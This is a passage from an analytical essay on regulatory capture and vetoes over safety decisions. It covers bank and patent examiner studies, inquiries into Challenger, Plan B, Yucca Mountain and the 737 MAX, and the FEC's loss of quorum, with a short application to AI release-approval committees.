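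The last result counts against the revolving door as the main cause of leniency, but some examiners may still have gone easy on banks in the hope of a job. Agarwal and colleagues used the share of examiners who moved into finance, taken from online CVs, to measure both the revolving door and the quality of the examiners. If good examiners are strict and also get hired, their strictness would partly hide the leniency of those hoping for a job. State examiners were also especially lenient with large banks, which pay their supervisors higher fees. Agarwal and colleagues point out that large banks employ more local people and are harder to understand, so this leniency fits all three explanations.

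Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues had read their evidence differently in a 2012 draft of *Inconsistent Regulators*, where they wrote that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states. In a letter to the researchers, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS 2012), which represents the state officials, called this conclusion insulting and said the draft contained no evidence for it. The 2013 version found no support for capture.

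The association also objected in its letter that state and federal examiners coordinate closely and often decide a rating together, so researchers can't always attribute it to one of them. But coordination should make the ratings more alike, which makes a persistent gap harder to dismiss. The results also held when Agarwal and colleagues left out the larger banks, where joint examinations were the normal practice. The association also noted that federal examiners were more likely both to downgrade and to upgrade, according to the draft, at the type of bank that made up 86% of one key tabulation. But in the 2013 tabulation for that type of bank, state examiners made 54% of the upgrades.

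The association's best point was that a harsher rating isn't necessarily correct, because examiners have to use judgement and state officials know local conditions. A state examiner who hesitates to downgrade a bank during a recession might be shielding the bank's owners, or she might be protecting local borrowers, as many voters would want. She would give the same rating either way. The rotation is very good evidence that it matters who examines a bank, but Carpenter and Moss's standard also requires evidence that the banks deliberately caused the leniency, and Agarwal and colleagues didn't find any.

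Before the two supervisors began taking turns, they had examined these banks at the same time. Agarwal and colleagues also found that after the change, ratings became milder relative to those of similar national banks and savings institutions whose supervision had stayed much the same. They attribute this to the stricter examiner being there only half the time. A company that alternates a strict reviewer with a lenient one might get useful data about both, but its reviews could be weaker than if both had to agree every time.

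### Patent examiners and their next employers

Researchers can study career incentives more closely in patents, because one named person makes each decision. An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office decides whether an invention deserves a patent and how broad its protection should be. Many examiners leave after a few years for better-paid jobs at law firms that file applications for inventors, so some examiners judge applications from firms they would like to work for.

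Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture*, linked just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them, and those examiners to the firms that later hired them. The patent office granted 63% of the applications. Examiners who later left to practise patent law had handled 7% of all the applications.

To see how the comparison works, suppose Dana grants 72% of the applications from Firm A, which later hires her, and 60% of those from Firm B. Her colleagues grant 66% of Firm A's and 62% of Firm B's, a 4-point difference which suggests that Firm A files better applications. Dana's difference is 12 points. Subtracting her colleagues' difference from hers removes the effects of her general leniency and the general quality of Firm A's applications, so neither can explain the remaining 8 points.

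In real data, Tabakovic and Wollmann found that examiners were between 8.5 and 11.9 percentage points more generous to a future employer, depending on the controls. The estimate was 8.5 after controlling for the general tendencies of both examiners and firms.

Some innocent explanations remain. Dana might have picked Firm A's easy cases, but the office assigns applications more or less at random within small groups of specialists. She might have come to admire the firm because its applications happened to be good, then granted more of them and applied for a job there. Or she and the firm might share an interest in one kind of invention. Tabakovic and Wollmann looked for patterns that job-seeking would produce but these explanations would not.

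If examiners want to please possible employers, they should also favour firms that never hired them. Tabakovic and Wollmann excluded the firm that later hired each examiner and still found an extra 5 points for other firms in the same ZIP code. The favouritism should also be stronger when jobs are plentiful. It averaged about 7 points in years of weak job growth and 16 in years of strong growth.

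Tabakovic and Wollmann also looked at where examiners had gone to college, because people often look for work near their old college and choose a college before they see a patent application. Examiners who later went into practice granted more patents to firms near their old colleges. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern, so loyalty to a home town is an unlikely explanation.

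The extra patents also seem to have been worse. Later patents cited those granted to a future employer 21% to 27% less often than others, and citations are a common but rough measure of quality. The protection was also broader. Examination normally adds about 65 words of limiting language to a patent's broadest claim, but it added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer when the applicant was a future employer. The evidence on breadth is weaker, because the claim text contained errors that nobody could reliably fix, and Tabakovic and Wollmann report in an appendix that some of the estimates shrink when they limit the influence of extreme values.

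A supervisor is supposed to review each of these decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the approval as mostly a rubber stamp, because supervisors have their own cases and the office rewards them for their unit's output. The supervisors are in much the same position as the overloaded reviewer in Aghion and Tirole's model.

Whether this amounts to capture depends on the definition. In Tabakovic and Wollmann's model, capture means that an employee gives a firm special treatment because they want to be hired there. Tabakovic and Wollmann think an unspoken understanding or a social norm would be enough, without any action by the firm, and they don't claim that leniency was the main reason firms hired anyone. Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that the law firms intended this result. Without that evidence, the study is strong evidence that the hope of a job changes individual decisions,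 but much weaker evidence that a faction had taken over the office.

### When employers prefer a strict examiner

Regulators can also improve their chances of a future job by being tough. A law firm that defends companies against the government may want to hire the government lawyer who gave its clients the most trouble. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite a 2015 study by deHaan and colleagues of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. The study found that firms that defended companies against the commission tended to hire its harsher lawyers.

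The same person can have both motives. Dana might be strict with most applicants to build a reputation and generous to the firms she hopes to join. The patent data fit this fairly well. Patents granted by examiners who later moved into practice received 6% to 9% more citations overall than their colleagues' patents, even though the ones they granted to future employers received far fewer. Tabakovic and Wollmann mention a similar result among credit analysts, who rate how likely companies are to repay their debts. Analysts gave slightly higher ratings to companies they later joined, but Kempf found that the analysts who moved were more accurate overall.

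A ban on taking such jobs could therefore do harm. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that it might discourage talented people from becoming examiners or lead examiners to work less hard, and they can't tell from their data whether the benefits would outweigh these harms. Excusing examiners from cases that involve likely employers would be a narrower remedy, but the favouritism Tabakovic and Wollmann found extended to firms across a whole neighbourhood, so those cases might be hard to identify.

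Counting the people who move between government and industry is even less informative than an approval rate. In *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Asaf Eckstein and two co-authors describe looking up the careers of 6,430 directors and executives at S&P 500 companies. They found 495, at 298 companies, who had worked in government. Only 128 of the 495 had stayed in the same sector, and few or none came from agencies such as the EPA or the Federal Aviation Administration. Over a third had started the new job within two years of leaving government.

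These figures suggest that not every regulator ends up running a company they used to regulate, but Eckstein and his co-authors counted only people at the top of very large companies. A survey like this would miss nearly all the patent examiners, who went to work for law firms, and it doesn't record how anyone decided cases while in government. Eckstein and his co-authors conclude that restrictions on such moves should vary with the agency and the job.

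### Five releases a year

The bank and patent studies worked because researchers had a great many decisions to compare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a bias as large as the one at the patent office (8.5 percentage points on an approval rate of 63%), with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers would need roughly 470 decisions that might be biased and another 470 for comparison. A committee that makes five decisions a year would take almost 190 years to produce that many.

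A more blatant bias could be detected sooner. If a change of membership raised the approval rate from 50% to 90%, about 20 decisions before the change and 20 after would probably be enough to detect it. Collecting them would still take eight years of releases, and with two-year terms the company could have replaced the whole committee several times by then.

The comparison would be hard to interpret in any case. A bank changes little in the year before the next examiner arrives, while an AI company's next model may be more capable than its last and have different safeguards. A committee that approves the new model despite worse test results may have lowered its standards, or it may have good reason to think the safeguards will hold. Usually, no second committee reviews the same model, and the committee's members don't judge rival developers' models.

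Researchers also need to know who made each decision. Each patent file names the examiner. The bank ratings were confidential, and even the state supervisors' association lacked the researchers' access to them, but the Federal Reserve had kept every rating and the name of the agency that gave it. Confidential records can therefore be enough if outsiders are allowed to study them. Minutes that say only "approved" would not be enough, because they would not show that a member started voting yes shortly before a promotion.

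A company makes many smaller decisions, such as whether a model passed a particular test or whether a team may skip a required check. If it assigned these to reviewers at random and recorded the results, it could compare the reviewers much as Agarwal and colleagues compared bank examiners. This might reveal a reviewer who is consistently lenient toward one team. It would probably miss a faction that cares about a single release, because the faction could leave the smaller decisions alone and use its influence only on that release.

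## Official inquiries into four safety approvals

Investigators studying a single decision have to reconstruct it from documents and testimony. Official inquiries have done this for decisions about a space shuttle launch, a contraceptive, a nuclear waste site and an airliner.

### Challenger, 1986

NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986, after an unusually cold night. It broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber rings called O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, and hot gas escaped through it. A presidential commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, investigated the accident. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs the approval of the launch almost hour by hour.

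A shuttle launch needed approval at four levels. Contractors first certified in writing that their hardware was ready. Project managers at NASA's centres endorsed the certificates, and Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, reviewed them. Jesse Moore, the head of space flight, chaired the final review. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, also had a veto in practice. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said the night before the launch that he would not go ahead over Thiokol's objection.

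Thiokol's engineers in Utah had heard that the temperature at launch would be about 26 degrees Fahrenheit. On the coldest earlier flight, the O-rings had been at 53 degrees, and more soot had got past the first seal than on any other flight. In a telephone conference that began at 8:45 p.m., Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Bob Lund, recommended against launching below 53 degrees. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, said he couldn't recommend a launch either.

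Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, disputed Thiokol's reading of the data. Kilminster then asked for five minutes off the line, and the break lasted half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that they weren't getting through. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision among themselves. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching. Nobody spoke when a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed.

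Contractors normally had to show that their hardware was ready to fly. That night the burden of proof was reversed, although the written rules hadn't changed. Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". His engineers couldn't prove it. Soot had also got past a seal on a launch at 75 degrees, which weakened the evidence linking such leaks to cold, and Boisjoly had no data to quantify his concern when NASA asked him to.

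Suppose the evidence had put the chance of a failed joint at one in five. That would prove neither that the joint would fail nor that it was safe. The shuttle would therefore fly if the engineers had to prove danger, and stay on the ground if the managers had to prove safety. Reversing the burden of proof has the same effect as changing the default outcome, but doesn't require anyone to amend a procedure.

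Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, confirmed that he had decided not to take Thiokol's objection to Aldrich. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Aldrich spoke by telephone about the storm facing the booster recovery ships, but Mulloy didn't mention the O-rings. Aldrich, Moore and the launch director all testified that they had not known of the objection. Aldrich and Moore also hadn't known that NASA had imposed a formal constraint on launches in July 1985 because of joint damage. Mulloy had waived that constraint for six flights in a row. Although Moore had the formal authority, managers two levels below him in effect decided this question.

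Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider and pointed out that the company itself had asked for the break. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, testified to the Rogers Commission that NASA had directed the company to reassess its data. McDonald also recalled Mulloy asking whether Thiokol expected NASA to wait until April. Mulloy accepted that he might have used some of those words but said they were out of context. NASA had no temperature limit for the joint, he said, and Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. He said he had not told Aldrich because the project had resolved the issue at its own level and no launch rule had been broken. Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to his own thinking.

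The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". It was also troubled by an apparent habit at Marshall of trying to resolve serious problems internally instead of reporting them.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied much the same evidence for years and came to a different conclusion. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argues that no group knowingly took a deadly risk to keep to the schedule. Engineers and managers had found O-ring damage after earlier flights, analysed it, and judged it acceptable. Each judgement then became the baseline for the next. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance". On her account, the managers who asked Boisjoly for numbers were applying NASA's usual standards for a technical argument, and reported to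 their superiors what they believed the rules required.

Some of the official evidence supports her. The Rogers Commission wrote that NASA and Thiokol failed to recognise the joint problem, then failed to fix it and "finally treated it as an acceptable flight risk". Aldrich testified that the booster project did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it left the erosion out of its anomaly reports to his office. Staff may therefore have omitted the damage because they thought it was normal, not because they wanted to hide it.

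*Power to Explore*, Marshall's official history, summarises the Commission as finding that the managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Vaughan's account is consistent only with "should have known". If she is right, no faction captured the launch decision, and a veto can stop working without anybody trying to disable it. The six waivers fit her account better than an explanation based on one night of pressure. The half-hour break fits the Commission's account better, because the managers made the final decision without the engineers and then presented it as the company's view. Even so, a customer's influence over one launch is not capture, because capture has to last. The drift Vaughan described did last, and investigators recognised it again after NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003 and had to reform its safety authority.

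### Plan B, 2004

Plan B is an emergency contraceptive that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved for prescription use in 1999. In April 2003 its maker applied to sell it over the counter. The Secretary of Health and Human Services held the power to decide but had delegated it to the FDA's commissioner, who had delegated it further down. For the first drug of its kind, two office directors in the FDA's drug centre would normally make the decision and sign the letter.

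In December 2003 the FDA's outside advisers voted 23 to 4 to recommend approval. Both office directors and their superior, the director of the Office of New Drugs, agreed. On May 6, 2004, the acting head of the drug centre, Steven Galson, signed a letter refusing the application.

The congressional audit office, GAO, examined the Plan B decision in *Food and Drug Administration* (2005). It found that the FDA had followed its general procedures, which let the head of the centre overrule subordinates, but that the case was unusual in several ways. Between 1994 and 2004, the agency decided 68 applications to move a drug from prescription to over-the-counter sale. Those reviews produced 94 formal letters, and the head of the centre signed only one, the Plan B refusal. Advisory committees considered 23 of the applications, and Plan B was the only one that the FDA turned down after its advisers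 had recommended approval.

The timing was also in dispute. The staff finished their reviews in April 2004, but four senior officials told GAO that management had told them months earlier that the answer would be no. Galson said he made the final decision only in the last few weeks, though he had been "90 percent sure" in January. On May 2, four days before the refusal, he e-mailed a colleague asking for help with language about how adolescents' minds develop.

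That language mattered because Galson's stated reason was that girls under 16 might behave differently from older users. Only 29 of the 585 people in the maker's main study were aged 14 to 16, and none were younger. He didn't think results from older teenagers could be applied to younger girls. His staff replied that the FDA had often extrapolated in this way, and that 82% of the study's participants aged 16 or under took the second pill on time, compared with 78% of the older ones. Galson admitted that the FDA had never before based an over-the-counter refusal on adolescents' cognitive development. But the FDA's head of paediatric therapeutics supported him, and one staff reviewer thought the sample of teenagers was too small to rule out riskier sexual behaviour.

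The FDA rejected most of the criticism. It replied that the head of the drug centre is responsible for all the centre's decisions and regularly takes part in controversial ones. It added that officials almost always discuss alternatives over time, and that no decision is made until a formal letter records it. The agency also objected to the statement in a draft of the audit report that the three directors had refused to sign. It said nobody had asked them to, because everybody knew that they disagreed. GAO corrected that wording and kept its findings.

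Overruling the staff doesn't by itself show capture. In 1998 an earlier head of the centre overruled reviewers and approved thalidomide as a treatment for leprosy. The auditors lacked evidence of why Galson had acted. They did not look at contacts between the FDA and the rest of the government, and the two most senior officials involved did not give them interviews.

A later lawsuit, *Tummino v. Torti*, filled part of the gap. In a 2009 ruling, the federal judge, Korman, drew on sworn depositions from the same officials. Sandra Kweder, the deputy director of the Office of New Drugs, testified that a superior had told her the White House was involved. Florence Houn, one of the two office directors, testified that the same superior had called a refusal the only way to appease the administration's supporters. John Jenkins, who headed the Office of New Drugs, recalled Galson saying that he had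 no choice and might lose his job if he disagreed. Each witness was reporting what someone else had said, but their accounts largely agreed, and Korman found that the commissioner had made the decision "at the behest of political actors" before the staff finished their reviews.

If Jenkins's account is accurate, the case is close to coercion. The judge set out no testimony that anyone threatened Galson. Galson seems to have inferred what would happen to him, like the committee members in the earlier example who notice that nobody who votes no gets a second term.

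The depositions also describe an attempt to influence the advisory committee through appointments. Normally the drug centre proposes members and sends the names up for clearance. This time the commissioner's office sent names down, and Kweder testified that many were active in the anti-abortion movement. The office described its aim as "balance of opinion". At least two of the new members seem to have been among the few who raised doubts, but with 23 votes in favour, they were far too few to change the outcome. Management got the result it wanted by taking the decision away from the people the committee was advising.

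Much of the later obstruction took the form of delay. Plan B's maker applied again in July 2004, this time for over-the-counter sale only to women aged 16 and over, and the FDA put off a decision. Susan Wood, who ran the agency's women's health office, resigned in August 2005 in protest at the delays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA's Actions on Pill Faulted*. The FDA allowed over-the-counter sales to adults in 2006. In 2011, under a president of the other party, it concluded that Plan B was safe to sell without restrictions, but Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius overruled it. Judge Korman struck down her restrictions in 2013, as FDA Law Blog's *Federal Court Orders FDA to Approve OTC Emergency Contraception Without Restrictions* (2013) recounts. The pressure evidently didn't depend on one administration or set of officials.

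Elected leaders are entitled to steer agencies, and some of their voters did want this drug restricted, but the FDA's legal power to require a prescription is meant to protect patients from drugs they can't use safely on their own. Galson accepted this, and wrote that he had not considered the morality of teenage sex. If the depositions are right, he gave a safety reason for a decision that others had made on different grounds.

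### Yucca Mountain, 2010

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has five members and normally decides by majority. A 1982 law, as later amended, named Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate site for storing America's most radioactive waste. The Department of Energy applied for permission to build there in 2008, and the law gave the NRC three years to decide. Then the Obama administration turned against the project, and in March 2010 the department asked to withdraw its application. An NRC licensing board denied the request. The commissioners began reviewing that ruling in August, while the agency's staff continued writing their safety report.

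Gregory Jaczko chaired the commission. According to NNBW's *Nuke chief hid information about Yucca*, he had been a science adviser to Senator Harry Reid of Nevada. Reid was the site's most powerful opponent. Jaczko had one vote in five on the application itself, but a 1980 reorganisation plan gave the chairman control over how the agency spent its budget, and he used this to stop the review.

In June 2011 the NRC's inspector general, Hubert Bell, reported on how the chairman did it. Bell's office had interviewed 39 people under oath over seven months. He summarised the findings at a hearing, and the House Committee on Energy and Commerce published the transcript as *The NRC Inspector General Report on the NRC Chairman's Unilateral Decision* (2012).

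Congress had not passed a budget by the end of September 2010, so it told agencies to keep spending at the previous year's level. In an October 4 memorandum on what this meant, senior NRC officials told staff to continue their Yucca Mountain work in line with the proposed 2011 budget, which called for the "orderly closure" of that work. A reader without the budget document could easily take the memorandum as an instruction to carry on. The wording came from the chairman's office, and soon afterwards Jaczko told the staff to stop writing the safety report.

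Jaczko had assured the agency's top manager that all the commissioners knew about the memorandum and supported it, but Bell found that he had "strategically provided" three of the four with varying amounts of information. William Magwood said that Jaczko had told him not to expect an abrupt end to the programme. William Ostendorff heard about the closure plan on October 1 and objected. Kristine Svinicki objected through her staff and said that she had never discussed the memorandum with Jaczko. Jaczko replied "You should have asked" when one commissioner confronted him afterwards, according to the subcommittee's chairman, John Shimkus.

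A majority of the commission disagreed with the result and could in principle have reversed it. On October 6 one commissioner formally proposed telling the staff to continue. Two others chose not to vote, so the proposal failed to get a majority and the chairman's instruction stood. This is the problem with delegated decisions described earlier. The memorandum had shifted the need for a majority from those who wanted to stop the safety report to those who wanted to finish it.

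The commission's vote on the licensing board's ruling also stalled. George Apostolakis abstained on August 10, and Jaczko, Svinicki and Ostendorff voted later that month. Jaczko withdrew his vote on August 30, Magwood voted in September, and Jaczko voted again on October 29. The written procedures gave members ten business days to vote and required a majority to approve any extension. But the commission didn't consistently enforce these rules, and by custom it did not make a result final until every member agreed on the text of the order. As a result, the case was still open in June 2011, eight months after the last vote. Any member could have held it up this way, but Shimkus argued that the chairman had a duty to make the commission follow its own rules.

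Bell did not find that Jaczko had broken the law. The NRC's general counsel had supported the decision to begin closing the programme, and Bell considered it consistent with the chairman's budget powers and with White House budget guidance. He was more critical of how Jaczko had treated his colleagues. The reorganisation plan requires the chairman to keep the commission "fully and currently informed", and Bell testified that giving each member different information didn't appear consistent with that duty. He also agreed that closing the review was a policy question that the whole commission should have decided.

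In *Statement of NRC Chairman Gregory B. Jaczko*, Jaczko wrote that the report confirmed his actions had been consistent with the law and his authority, in a complicated matter on which dedicated people disagreed. Henry Waxman, a senior Democrat, said at the hearing that Congress had since approved money to close out the review, which suggested that the chairman had read the budget correctly. Bell had found no sign that the president had contacted Jaczko about the review. He also noted that any commissioner could bring a policy matter to a vote by writing a memorandum and winning a majority.

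That last point is true but doesn't help Jaczko much, since a commissioner can't write a memorandum about a plan that nobody has explained. A better defence is that he was carrying out the policy of an elected government. But the 1982 law required the NRC to judge the application, and Congress had not repealed it. By stopping the safety report, he kept the commission from receiving the evidence it was supposed to base its decision on.

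The report was almost finished. In a letter released by the NRC, a commissioner wrote that the volume on long-term safety had gone to a senior official on July 15, 2010, for permission to publish. The staff had wanted to release it early, but Jaczko had told them to keep to the published schedule. The licensing hearing formally stopped in September 2011, according to GAO. A federal appeals court ordered the NRC to resume its review in 2013, and the NRC's *Key Documents* dates the volume to October 2014. The volume concluded that the design would meet the long-term safety requirements. Nevada still has no repository, so the four-year delay gave whoever wanted the project stopped most of what they wanted.

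The inspector general's report also described the chairman intimidating staff members who disagreed with him, according to AP (2011). The intimidation may have made his other methods easier to use, but the memorandum, the selective briefings and the unfinished vote would have worked just as well without it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2012 to 2019

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) held the formal veto, because no American airliner design can enter service until the FAA certifies it.

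Boeing, however, did much of the checking. American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf while the manufacturer pays them. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees, and the FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen staff. In a timeline published in June 2020, the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA had delegated about a third of the 737 MAX's certification plans at the start of the project and nearly nine tenths by late 2016.

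The arrangement makes sense because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than any outsider could. But it also leaves the regulator dependent on what the company's staff choose to pass on. The inspector general's second report, in February 2021, found that the FAA did not fully understand MCAS until after the first crash. Boeing had presented the software as a modification of an existing system and said it would rarely activate. It later gave the software more power over the aircraft without making the significance of the change clear to the FAA's engineers.

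The House transportation committee's September 2020 report gives the most detailed account of how this happened. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, in which 39% of the FAA representatives who responded perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey didn't measure how often pressure changed a finding, but Boeing conducted it before either crash, so hindsight can't have influenced the answers.

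Sometimes the FAA's own specialists did object, and their managers overruled them. Specialists wanted Boeing to protect the 737 MAX's rudder cables from fragments of a disintegrating engine. Boeing argued that a redesign was impractical, and FAA managers accepted its position. Much the same happened when Boeing removed some of the lightning protection from the 787's wings. Neither issue contributed to the two MAX crashes, but in both cases the managers had the same evidence as the specialists and overruled them after Boeing appealed.

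Boeing replied that it had cooperated with the investigation, learned hard lessons and changed both the aircraft and its own organisation. Both Boeing and the FAA had maintained that the certification complied with the rules. The committee largely agreed, and took this as proof that the rules were inadequate. The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, and senior Republicans on the committee objected that expert reviews had called for improving the system, not replacing it. An advisory panel appointed by the transportation secretary had reported in January 2020 that delegation was basically sound and that the FAA had followed its process.

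Congress changed the system in December 2020 but did not abolish it. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who do delegated work, manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS, and company supervisors face penalties for interfering with the FAA's representatives. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the same law reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit in ways that left less room for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings used to decide who loses a job.

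A month before that panel reported, the plug filling an unused door opening had blown off a new 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it. The failure was in production rather than design approval, but it delayed the return of Boeing's privileges. In May 2025 the FAA renewed the company's delegated authority for three years. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume some of the final safety sign-offs on individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, which the agency had taken away in 2019 and 2022. Boeing and the FAA were to issue these certificates in alternate weeks, an arrangement with much the same advantages and drawbacks as the alternating bank examinations.

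### How the cases compare

| Case | Formal veto | How control moved | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | NASA's top managers, and in practice the contractor | Customer pressure, a reversed burden of proof, information that stopped two levels down | Towards approval |
| Plan B | FDA office directors, by delegation | Superiors took back the decision, and the man who signed reportedly feared for his job | Towards refusal |
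| Yucca Mountain | Five commissioners | Budget wording, selective briefing, a vote that nobody finished | Towards refusal |
| 737 MAX | FAA | Delegation to the applicant's staff, missing information, managers who overruled specialists | Towards approval |

In all four cases, officials largely followed the formal procedure, so an investigator who checked only for compliance with written rules would have found little wrong. The Rogers Commission found that NASA had held every required review. Auditors found that the FDA had followed its general procedures, Bell found the NRC chairman's budget decision lawful, and the FAA's process for the 737 MAX complied with the rules.

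The two approvals depended on keeping bad news from the people who could have acted on it. Moore might well have stopped the Challenger launch had he known of Thiokol's objection, but because he didn't know, nobody had to persuade him. In the FDA refusal, by contrast, everybody had the same data, and senior officials moved the decision. In the NRC refusal, a majority would probably have let the staff finish, so the chairman had to keep the question from reaching them in a form they could vote on. In both refusals, doing nothing favoured the side that wanted to refuse.

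The evidence that somebody intended the result also varies. It is strongest for Yucca Mountain, where witnesses described the chairman's preparations, and fairly strong for Plan B once the depositions are added. For the 737 MAX, there is good evidence that Boeing pressed for lenient treatment, but the FAA relied on the company partly because the agency lacked staff and expertise. Challenger is the weakest case for capture, because Vaughan's explanation fits most of the facts without involving a faction.

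Records made before the dispute became public, or testimony from people who had objected at the time, exposed each case. Thiokol's engineers had put their recommendation on charts and sent them to NASA. The FDA's reviewers had signed written opinions. An NRC commissioner had put his disagreement in a memorandum, and Boeing had surveyed its own staff. If Thiokol's engineers had only complained to one another, the Rogers Commission would have had much less evidence.

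### What an inquiry can't show

Because most inquiries follow failures, they lack a comparison group. Suppose managers overrule their specialists before 100 launches out of 1,000, and two of those 100 fail. If 18 of the other 900 also fail, the failure rate is 2% in both groups and overruling the specialists made no difference. If only one of the 900 fails, overruling them raised the risk about eighteenfold. In either case, an inquiry into one of the two failures would find the same worried engineer and impatient manager.

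Of these inquiries, only GAO's compared its case with other decisions. It looked at 67 other drug decisions, which is why the auditors could call the Plan B process unusual with some confidence. But none of those drugs was a contraceptive, so the comparison can't show whether the process was unusual because of the officials or because of the drug.

Hindsight is hardest to correct for in the Challenger case. The engineers had worrying but inconsistent data before the launch and could not quantify the risk. Their warning looked obviously right only after the accident. If the O-rings had held, Mulloy could have pointed to a twenty-fifth successful flight, and no commission would have investigated how he prevailed over the engineers.

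Investigators can also find only what their powers allow. The auditors and the judge studied the same drug refusal, but GAO left contacts with the White House out of its study, while the lawyers in the court case could question officials about them under oath. Someone who read only the 2005 audit would have learned that the decision was strange, but not that anyone outside the agency was involved in it.

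Politics affects which cases get an inquiry. Members of Congress who disliked the outcome requested the investigations of both Plan B and Yucca Mountain, and Waxman complained that the Republicans examining Jaczko's secrecy had excluded Democrats from witness interviews. Wrongful refusals are also easier to overlook than wrongful approvals because their victims are harder to identify. Investigators can list the people killed in a crash and when they died, but nobody can name the women who became pregnant because a pharmacy couldn't sell them a pill. Four well-documented cases, two approvals and two refusals, are therefore very weak evidence of which kind of error is more common.

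## Court rulings and personnel records: appointments, removals and vacancies

Gregory Jaczko couldn't choose his fellow commissioners, so he used a budget memorandum to stop the Yucca Mountain review. Presidents and senators can choose commissioners or leave their seats empty. Court rulings and personnel records give the exact dates of such decisions, so they usually show who gained or lost a veto and when, though the reasons are much less clear.

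### Rules written before the first case

In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast explained how politicians can steer an agency without giving it orders. Politicians can't watch everything an agency does, and punishing it afterwards is difficult. They can instead write its procedures, including who bears the burden of proof, so that the groups they favour start every case with an advantage. For example, a drug company had to prove that a new drug was safe and effective, whereas EPA had to prove that a chemical was dangerous before restricting it. This could affect the result even if nobody lobbied the agency about a particular chemical.

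Membership rules, such as caps on each party's seats or seven-year terms, can also influence decisions long after the legislators who passed them have left office.

At least one test went against the theory. Woods surveyed US state administrators about requirements to carry out cost-benefit analyses and similar studies before making rules. Administrators in agencies with these requirements thought elected politicians had less influence over the rules. They may be wrong, but a procedure meant to control an agency might also give its staff technical grounds for resisting political pressure.

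### Four votes out of six

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) regulates American campaign finance, not safety, but it clearly shows how membership rules create a veto. It has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. Garrett (2025), in *Federal Election Commission*, explains that most substantive decisions, including enforcement, need four votes. Three members can therefore block any case, and each party has usually had three.

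According to a count that Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner, made when she left in 2017, the commission deadlocked on 2.9% of substantive votes in enforcement cases in 2006 and 30% in 2016. The rise doesn't show which side was at fault. Ravel blamed Republicans for not enforcing the law, but Republican commissioners said they were refusing to stretch it.

With fewer than four members, the commission lacks a quorum and can't even deadlock. According to Garrett, it lost its quorum for six months in 2008, for about nine months in 2019 and 2020, and for about six more months later in 2020. The fourth loss began on May 1, 2025, and had lasted 19 months by early December 2026.

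The Federal Election Commission (FEC) lost its quorum after three departures, only one of which was a dismissal. Sean Cooksey, a Republican, resigned in January 2025 to work for the vice president. President Trump removed Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat, at the end of that month, though she disputed his right to do so. Allen Dickerson, a Republican, resigned at the end of April, which left three members. If Weintraub had stayed, the commission would have kept its quorum until October, when a third Republican resigned. Trump then took more than nine months to nominate anyone, according to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026), and the Senate held no hearing until November 2026.

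In the year before May 2025, the FEC closed 180 enforcement cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator* (2026) reported in October 2026 that the FEC had since resolved no cases and imposed no penalties, while its backlog had doubled in a year to 307. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) adds that nearly a third of the backlog was approaching the five-year time limit for enforcement, so further delay could permanently shield the accused in those cases from penalties.

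Campaigns can keep raising and spending money while the FEC can't fine them, which favours people who are willing to take risks. Cautious people are worse off because they can't get guidance. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of Congress, asked whether she could spend campaign funds on childcare, and the FEC couldn't tell her. The remaining federal enforcement is left to the Justice Department, which can still prosecute campaign finance crimes and answers to the president.

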